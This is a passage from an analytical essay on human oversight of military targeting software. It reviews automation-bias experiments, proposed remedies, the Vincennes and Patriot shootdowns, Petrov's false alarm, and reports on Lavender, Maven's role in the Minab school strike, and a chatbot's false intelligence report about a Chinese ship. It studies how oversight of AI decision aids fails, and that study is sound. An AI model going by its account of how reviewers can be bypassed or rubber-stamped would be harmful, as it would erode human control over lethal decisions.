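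A confidence figure helps most if it changes with the circumstances. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 instructor pilots use a decision aid for icing in a simulator. Those who saw continuously updated information about the aid's confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. In targeting, "90% confident" is informative only if about 90% of such recommendations are right, and an army can't check this without investigating what it hit.

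The officer also needs to know where the evidence came from and how old it is. Three indicators that a house contains a fighter amount to only one if they all depend on the same phone, even though they look convincing side by side. A screen could group indicators by source. It could also show when the camera took the picture, so that the officer can tell whether children might have arrived since.

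Telling officers that software selected the targets could make them care less about the people on the list, if a finding about job applicants also holds for targets. *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an essay by US Army War College professors Hill and Gerras, cites the research, by Shane Schweitzer and others. People judged applicants to be less capable of complex thoughts and emotions if an algorithm had selected them than if a human analyst had. The interface should still disclose the source, because officers need it to judge how reliable the information is.

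Showing alternatives, such as "possibly a fuel tanker", reminds the officer that a label is a guess. But more information can make people perform worse. In Mitchell's experiment, people performed worst with the mode that warned of busy periods and suggested delays. The forecast led them to try to perfect the schedules of all four drones at once, and they became overwhelmed.

### Tests of remedies

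Explanations are the most popular remedy and have a mixed record. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, some studies found that explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them more likely to do so. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer a reason in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five studies, 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Whether explanations reduced overreliance depended partly on how hard the maze was and how hard the explanation was to understand. People seem to check advice when checking is easier than the alternative. By that logic, a picture that marks the supposed launch tubes would help more than a paragraph of reasons, because the officer can see at once whether the tubes are there.

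In the military experiments, explanations made Israeli personnel less reluctant to follow AI. Labels had no detectable effect in the Australian Army Research Centre's shooting experiment, but the labels showed what the software identified without explaining why.

Another remedy forces people to think before they see or accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment where 199 people had to replace ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Depending on the design, people had to decide before the advice appeared, wait for it, or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Those who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

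Judging before seeing the software's advice does not stop people from deferring to it if they lack confidence in their own judgment. Participants in the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues judged first and still gave way in most disagreements. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so judging first may still have reduced how often they gave way. An unaided first judgment also takes as long as identifying the target without software, so an army that bought the software to save that time is unlikely to welcome this remedy.

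Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two cheaper interventions. A reflection machine asks the officer questions, such as what else the object could be or what would change their mind. A defeater is a built-in signal that gives a reason to doubt a recommendation. An undercutting defeater warns of a problem with the data, such as dust covering the lens. A rebutting defeater supplies evidence for a different conclusion, such as a second camera's view of a farmer loading hay.

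Jovchevski and colleagues propose both but report no test of either on targeting. They acknowledge that officers may come to answer the questions mechanically, that too many warnings could overload them, and that reflection machines don't suit decisions people must make within seconds. Spending 30 seconds on questions for each of 1,000 recommendations would add more than eight hours. A defeater also works only if the system has the contrary evidence, so no warning will appear when the software gives a wrong result with high confidence and no other sensor detected the truck.

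Supervisors can instead plant false recommendations to keep reviewers alert. Airport security systems do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The idea is that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005) found that people missed about 7% of target objects when half the displays contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, supervisors would need to add 89 false ones to raise the share of wrong recommendations to 10%. Reviewing the added ones would take 7.4 hours at five minutes each.

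Bainbridge warns that artificially raising the rate of computer failure would make operators distrust the computer. Supervisors who plant false targets could avoid some of this distrust by revealing each one right after the officer's decision and keeping it out of the software's real record. A worse danger with live weapons is that an officer could approve a planted target and it could reach a gun crew. Planted targets would need a separate safeguard that blocks them even if the officer approves them.

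Training is a safer place to expose operators to software failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the software failing during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but the training did not fully remove the risk of following a wrong one. The military evidence is weaker. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point results suggest training against automation bias could be effective, but Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with civilians and did not test a training course.

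Error rates also depend on what an organisation holds people accountable for. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, people made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy, and more when they were accountable for a separate tracking task. An army that judges its officers by the number of targets they process should expect more errors too.

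Reviewers may make faster progress if they spend their time unevenly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline cases or on the system's typical mistakes. An army can't skip reviewing a strike because it looks routine, but it can vary the time it spends on each review. Spending five minutes on each of 1,000 recommendations takes about 83 hours. The same total would allow 21 minutes for each of 200 doubtful recommendations and one minute for each of the rest. This helps only if the software can identify which cases are doubtful.

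None of these tests measured the illusion of control, the desire for predictability or the moralisation of machines, so the entries in the last column of the table are predictions.

| Remedy | Tested on a military task? | Cost in time | Possible effect on the three biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Yes, in Israel | Reading time for every recommendation | Could satisfy the desire for predictability without making the software any more predictable |
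| First judgment before advice | No direct comparison | A full identification without help | Could strengthen the illusion of control, since the officer does more work, unless a record shows how often the advice prevailed |
| Reflection machine | No | Time to answer each question | Could remind officers that the moral decision is theirs, but a conversational version could seem to have a conscience of its own |
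| Defeaters | No | Time to weigh each warning | Could make the software's failures easier to foresee, and create false security when no warning appears |
| Planted false cases | No | Review of every added case | Could reduce the illusion of control by showing officers how many mistakes they miss |
| Training with failures | No | Initial and repeated practice | Could replace an imagined character, such as a "cautious" drone, with knowledge of how the software fails |

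### War at machine speed

Hill and Gerras argue that people will not be able to control individual decisions in a high-intensity war, regardless of interface design. Sensors and autonomous weapons will require decisions faster than people can make them, and every delay will make later recommendations more out of date. Officers who cannot slow the flow of recommendations will resort to shortcuts that clear the backlog but leave them only nominally in control. They may approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the software, or change its settings without permission so that it handles more cases by itself.

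The essay's title refers to an episode of the comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and Ethel wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. They hide the ones they miss in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to run faster. An army that assumed its reviewers were keeping up because they had no backlog could make the same mistake.

Software can block some of these shortcuts by refusing bulk approvals and recording every change of settings, but it can't give officers more time. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each recommendation can review at most 180 in an hour, and neither explanations nor training can raise that limit.

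Removing the person from direct control makes sense in some tasks. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, they are to stay out of the loop but watch closely. Kahn argues that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security, and that armed forces should also rely on testing, design and training. But catapult launches vary little and involve no enemy deception, whereas an enemy who hides among civilians creates situations that the software's testers may never have tried.

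Amoroso and colleagues narrow the argument from speed by distinguishing two reasons time can be scarce. It can be inherently scarce, as when a nuclear missile will land within 30 minutes of its launch, or scarce because commanders expect people to keep up with the software. A ship's crew can't choose how fast a missile approaches. But when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, an army that gives its officers 20 seconds has chosen that limit.

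Faster software may not give people more time, even where time is inherently scarce. Amoroso and colleagues consider the proposal to give leaders longer to decide by using AI to detect nuclear launches sooner. Someone must verify the detection because a false alarm could be catastrophic, and this may take up the time the software saved. If AI reports a launch four minutes earlier but the report takes six minutes longer to verify, leaders have two minutes less to decide.

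Hill and Gerras could reply that an enemy who skips the review will strike first, so the slower army isn't really free to choose its pace. This argument is persuasive when the target is a rocket launcher about to fire, but much less so when it is a fighter asleep at home. The essay doesn't measure the harm caused by delay in either case, or show that the software would be accurate enough without the officer. For example, a system that acted on 1,000 recommendations an hour would make 100 wrong strikes an hour if 10% of the recommendations were wrong.

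Bainbridge addressed the same problem in industrial processes that can fail within seconds. Her conclusion was that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build it if they can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable. For weapons, speed can therefore justify removing the reviewer only where the software is reliable by itself or where commanders have confined it to a place where it can't harm anyone by mistake. Elsewhere, the army can limit recommendations to the number its officers can review. Eleven officers, each spending five minutes per recommendation, can review 1,056 in an eight-hour shift, so a commander could cap the software's output at that number and let the remaining targets wait.

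## Accident investigations in air defence and missile warning

Air-defence crews have had to make decisions within about a minute for decades, since long before targeting systems used machine learning. After a mistake, investigators can sometimes compare what the equipment recorded with what the crew believed, which provides rare evidence of how people use automation in real danger. Official inquiries examined an American cruiser's shooting down of an airliner in 1988 and Patriot missile batteries' shooting down of two friendly aircraft in 2003. People who want humans to make these decisions most often cite a third case, a Soviet false alarm in 1983, although it is the least well documented of the three.

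### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai and had left 27 minutes late. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

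The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and displays, recorded the morning's data on tape. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the tapes with the crew's accounts.

| | On the tapes | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 13,000 feet at launch | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
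| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A code of the kind airliners send, though military aircraft can send it too | A military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters |
| Path | Inside the airway, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre line | Leaving the usual route and moving into an attack position |

The identification supervisor probably linked the military code to the airliner because of a badly designed control. To query an aircraft's transponder, the supervisor used a separate device that picked up replies from one chosen area. This area had to be moved by hand to follow an aircraft, and the supervisor left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Investigators think a military aircraft on the ground replied, and that unusual atmospheric conditions carried its signal to the ship. The supervisor announced a possible F-14,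 and someone added that label to the large screen in front of the captain. The main Aegis computer never linked the military code to the airliner.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The captain received correct altitude reports until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A petty officer then began reporting, and eventually yelling, that it was descending, although the petty officer's own console would have shown it climbing. One suggestion is that the petty officer confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced that an attack is coming unconsciously distort data to fit that belief.

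The displays made this mistake easy to miss. The four large screens that the captain and senior officers watched could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on smaller consoles. The officer in charge of air defence had one of these consoles in front of him but trusted his colleagues' reports and didn't check it. Captain Will Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on that officer. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later recommended looking at ways to put "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

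Not everyone thought the aircraft was a fighter. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. On USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, operators took it for a regular airline flight, and the captain judged that it was no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and the ship was not in the gunfight.

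### Did the crew reject a correct answer?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion because the crew rejected the system's correct output.

According to Crowe's review in the US Department of Defense report on the 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. It supplied an altitude, a speed and a code, from which a person could have worked out that the aircraft was probably an airliner. A crew member had already labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast.

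The supervisor believed a misleading reading from one instrument, which is closer to automation bias than to algorithm aversion. The air-defence officer then believed colleagues who had misreported the reading from another. The main system's data were right and the people were wrong, but they mostly failed to notice those data. There is no sign that anyone decided to distrust the computer.

Senior officers disagreed about whether accurate reports would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe considered neither error decisive. He reasoned that the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy approaching at five or six miles a minute and ignoring radio warnings.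 An attacker could also have climbed, followed an airway and sent a civilian code.

Removing the crew from the decision might not have helped either. Aegis has a mode in which it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it. The airliner would have met the criteria "unidentified, approaching and not answering", but not criteria that required the aircraft to be descending. Giving one officer the sole job of checking spoken reports against the consoles would have been a more promising change. The air-defence officer was also handling radio reports about the sea battle and the air threat, and Fogarty recommended ending that double duty.

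### The Patriot shootdowns

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic request for identification, got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

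A Patriot battery also shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies the pilot killed as Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking the battery for an enemy missile system.

In the Tornado case, the British board found faults in the battery, the aircraft and the airspace planning. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because engineers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification system had failed, probably through a loss of power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew. The battery did not have the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. Airspace planners had set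 the route home without considering where the batteries were.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery lacked its own link to headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other aircraft's identification system was working. A crew that could see this would have been more likely to override the computer.

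The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. The crew followed the rules of engagement and launched the missile themselves, so a rule requiring a human in the loop would not have prevented the Tornado's loss. The crew needed a reason to doubt the system's classification of the aircraft, or permission to wait before firing.

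Waiting to fire was also dangerous, because some of the missiles were real. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Its task force concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with so many friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also criticised the encrypted identification system, which had performed badly in many exercises without anyone fixing it.

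Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, so the two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 flights. They also make up 2 of the 11 targets that the task force describes, or 18%, though this figure is only a rough guide because the full report is classified. The second figure is still closer to what a crew needs to know, because a crew deciding whether to fire is looking at a target that the computer has already classified as a missile.

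Scott McCarthy examined the Tornado case in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using a method meant to explain how an organisation allowed an accident rather than assign blame. McCarthy's requirements include a backup way to identify aircraft and enough operator control to stop an engagement already under way. That control would give the crew another chance after launch, but only if they received new information before the missile reached the aircraft.

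### How the Army and Navy divide the work

Patriot and Aegis have much the same functions. With either system, operators can identify targets themselves, approve targets it recommends, or supervise while it fires by itself. Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army and Navy use these functions.

The Army's 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics described its training as rote drills that did little to develop judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged trust in the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a mode that required an operator to confirm the target, and the operator confirmed the wrong one. John Hawley, who studied Patriot crews, concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is in practice fully automatic.

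The Navy tended to rely more on its sailors than on automation. Several sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual warns that identification equipment may malfunction and makes the crew responsible for the outcome. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach rules out disaster.

The comparison shows how much freedom an organisation has in assigning human roles, but not which arrangement is safer. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. It also tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the right identification reply doesn't arrive, which offers little protection against shooting down an airliner. A fair test would compare the numbers of correct and mistaken engagements under each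 approach in similar conditions.

### Petrov's false alarm

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

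In interviews years later, Petrov said he had expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the warning system was new and did not fully trust it, and other sources showed no sign of an attack. He also said he had been far from certain. The Soviet Union never published an inquiry, so this account depends heavily on Petrov's own memory.

Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false, but he did not control any weapons. His superiors and the country's leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and ground radars could have checked for approaching missiles. A system that sent the alarm directly to the leaders would have removed one safeguard, but nobody knows whether that would have led to war.

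His doubts were also statistically reasonable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a surprise attack comes on one night in 100,000, and that the system always detects it but also gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Over 100,000 nights, it would give one real alarm and about 100 false ones, so any single alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. Even when a warning system is fairly reliable, its warnings of a very rare event are usually false.

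Engineers could have written a similar rule into the software, such as one requiring radar confirmation whenever the satellites reported only a few missiles. Petrov reached his conclusion without such a rule, using knowledge of nuclear strategy that was not built into the system. This is the case's best argument for a human role, because designers can't anticipate every situation in which outside knowledge will matter.

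### Why Petrov does not settle the argument

Like Petrov, the crew of the Vincennes used outside knowledge. They knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, that intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend, and that Iranian fighters had flown during an earlier sea battle. This knowledge was mostly accurate, but it led them to mistake an airliner for a fighter, whereas Petrov's expectations had helped him reject a false warning. Petrov's case therefore has to be considered alongside the Vincennes, which is evidence that people can introduce mistakes as well as catch those made by machines.

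The three cases differ in what people could check and what they feared. Petrov was not in a battle and had sources of information besides the satellites. If he was wrong to report a false alarm, radar might still have revealed the attack. Rogers believed that his ship was about to come under air attack. He had less than four minutes from first hearing of the threat, and less than one at the end. Nearly everything he heard about the aircraft came through people who had already decided what it was. The Patriot crew had a minute and almost no independent information. Three cases can't establish a general rule, but these suggest that a person is more useful when they have a second source of evidence and can safely delay.

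Petrov was also lucky. If the United States had launched five missiles to destroy Soviet command posts before a larger attack, the same reasoning would have delayed the warning, and people would now cite him as an officer who ignored a working machine.

### What accident investigations miss

Investigators rarely study crews who made the right decision. According to a US Department of Defense report, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio in the month before the Vincennes shootdown. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. The report gives these figures but does not examine how the crews decided not to fire. Near misses may be recorded only when someone complains. In June 1988, a British Airways flight nearly collided with another civilian aircraft after obeying an American warship's instruction to turn, and Dubai's air traffic controllers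 protested.

Petrov's case has the opposite problem, because people remember it as a dramatic success. It doesn't show how often other officers dismissed false alarms, or passed them on to superiors who dismissed them. Neither kind of case can therefore be used to estimate a rate of human error.

Hindsight makes missed clues look more obvious than they were, and also distorts memory. Several Vincennes crew members remembered seeing an altitude of about 7,800 feet before or at launch, and one said he couldn't get the figure out of his mind. Investigators traced one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet to a moment 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. Without the tapes, they might have concluded that the aircraft had been diving.

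The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and outside its normal corridor. He later reviewed the investigation that contradicted this account, and concluded that Iran bore the principal responsibility and that the ship's crew had done nothing culpable.

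Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that leaked early findings faulted the operators and not Aegis. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence officer for failing to check the reports, but Crowe objected and the defence secretary had it withdrawn. Without their intervention, the officer could have become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

An investigation can also push later crews towards the opposite mistake. In 1987, an Iraqi jet hit USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship did not fire back. The Pentagon then revised its rules to make clear that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the influences on Rogers's decision to fire on Iran Air Flight 655 a year later.

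These older systems also differ from software that learns from data. Engineers wrote the criteria that Patriot used to recognise a missile, so the British board could examine them and conclude that they were too broad. A machine-learning model may have no written criteria to inspect. The accidents are therefore better evidence of how crews behave than of how newer software fails.

An inquiry into a strike that relied on such software would need the model, the data it received and a record of what each person saw. Even the excellent tapes from the Vincennes did not record what the captain and two other senior officers did at their consoles, so investigators had to rely on those officers' memories.

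## Reports from Gaza, Ukraine and the 2026 war with Iran

Most of what is publicly known about newer targeting software in war comes from journalists, whose sources are often unnamed officers or companies with a commercial interest. No inquiry has published the kind of data that showed what information the Vincennes crew had. The reports describe in some detail how a review can fail, but they seldom show how often this happened.

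### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military reportedly used one program in Gaza, Habsora ("Gospel" in English), to propose buildings as targets and another, Lavender, to propose people. The Conversation relays a 2023 report that Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", and that a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and their homes as possible targets. A third program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked person went home, often to their family.

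These programs are decision-support systems, and a person still authorised each strike, but according to the investigation this authorisation was often a formality. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source compared the staff to a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target, only to confirm that it was a man.

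Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes evidence that Lavender made errors as much as 10% of the time. According to the investigation, this figure came from a manual check of several hundred names, after which the army approved the lists for wide use. If the rate held for everyone on the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. An officer who confirms only that the target is male can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian wrongly marked as a fighter.

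The length of the list doesn't fully explain the short reviews. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. Fifty officers working eight-hour shifts could finish the longer reviews in a month. That is a long delay in a war, but an army that had mobilised on a large scale could have assigned more officers or reviewed fewer names.

All of this comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Many outlets reported their claims, which can make the claims look better confirmed than they are. The Guardian's coverage, for example, is not independent confirmation, because +972 shared the accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024).

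The Israeli military disputed the account in an April 2024 statement to the Guardian, denying that it used AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people officers could attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military described the system's purpose and rules, while the officers described what they did. A database becomes a target list if officers treat each entry as a decision, and according to Nordot, the sources said they treated the output "as if it were a human decision". But the officers also said the army had waived thorough checks, which directly contradicts the military's statement. Only the orders and logs from those weeks could show who is right.

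Later reporting focused more on the rules commanders set. The officers in the Lavender investigation had already described limits on civilian deaths of 15 or 20 for a strike on a low-level member of Hamas and as many as 100 for a strike on a commander. In December 2024 the New York Times, drawing on military records and interviews, reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack that day, but said its conduct was lawful.

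These limits could matter more than the software's error rate. Over 100 strikes on low-level suspects, a limit of 15 civilians per strike allows up to 1,500 bystander deaths. If the software wrongly marked 10 of the suspects, a perfect reviewer would cancel those 10 strikes, saving the 10 suspects and up to 150 bystanders. The rules would still allow up to 1,350 bystander deaths in the other 90 strikes, and the officer could not lower that ceiling by judging better who is a fighter. These figures are the maximum the rules allow, not an estimate of what happened.

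### Maven and the strike on Minab

American forces used the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control system made by Palantir, in the war with Iran. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Keating, Maven enabled them to strike 1,000 targets on the first day, 28 February 2026. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that drawing up lists of proposed targets took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

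One of the places hit that day was the Shajaret Tayebe Primary School in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says a UN fact-finding mission reported that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other counts of the dead are higher. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, and Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a figure of at least 175.

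Turse reported in March that the Pentagon had blamed a US "targeting error" in its early findings. The military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility in September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

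Whether AI played a part is harder to establish. The fullest account comes from anonymous people involved in the internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg. They said military databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By their account, Maven then included the site among its recommended targets, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. The staff also missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder.

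Other sources blame human failures rather than AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that it was already hard to find people for the work in 2017.

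Both accounts could be true, because software can recommend a site from an outdated record and people can fail to check it. Staff compiling the list by hand from the same database could also have included the school. Maven would have made the mistake more likely only if it left staff less time to check each site, or if they trusted its recommendation more than they would have trusted a database entry. Bloomberg's sources suggest that both happened, but the Pentagon has published nothing that would test either claim.

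David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, which nobody had seriously disputed. Pentagon officials also stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes, but a person can make the final decision without learning that the building is a school.

Organisational decisions may have removed a separate safeguard. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role. Nobody checked the school, although it was a fixed site and planners could have asked for a recent image of every building on the list before the first launch.

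Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. These flags resemble the defeaters that Jovchevski and colleagues proposed. The military has also added more open-source intelligence, which may help more, because a second look at the same outdated record would probably repeat the mistake. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. No published results show whether the changes catch more errors.

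The official inquiry might answer some of this. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, the inquiry began in March, and investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike. On 13 July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 15 October Bloomberg reported, again from unnamed sources, that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections. As of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

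### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

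*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

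Officials caught the error only just before the planned operation, according to the CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They looked into the intelligence behind the report and learned that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN's account does not explain who ordered this check or what prompted it. The next such error would probably be caught if the check was routine, but might be missed if it depended on one officer happening to be suspicious.

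One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The assessment of how serious the episode was therefore rests on one anonymous person's judgment, although boarding a Chinese ship by force could plainly have led to a confrontation.

Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it against the manifest. It fits the report's readers less well because, as far as CNN's account shows, they did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo and were trusting what looked like a colleague's work. Officers who are suspicious of machines cannot apply that suspicion to a report if they don't know a machine helped produce it.

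Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. The standard format probably made this worse, because a rough note reading "the chatbot thinks these may be nuclear components" would have prompted questions that the finished report did not.

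The officials in the loop stopped this operation. They could look at the underlying intelligence and had not yet done anything irreversible.

### Drones without an operator in Ukraine

Most attack drones in Ukraine have a pilot who chooses the target. Jamming often cuts the radio link, so developers have added software that keeps the drone on course for a target the pilot has already picked. In a few reported attacks, the software rather than the pilot chose the target.

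*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion article arguing for a treaty, describes a 2024 attack by a swarm of ten drones on a field near Bakhmut. The attack killed at least two combatants, probably the first people autonomous drones had killed. The main source for this is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said that AI identified the targets. He said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

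A manufacturer has a commercial reason to make such a claim, since it advertises a capability that other companies may lack. The claim is also a damaging admission, because if everything in the area dies, the attack's legality depends almost entirely on whoever chose the area and what they knew about the people in it. The claim is not evidence that the software could have recognised a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender.

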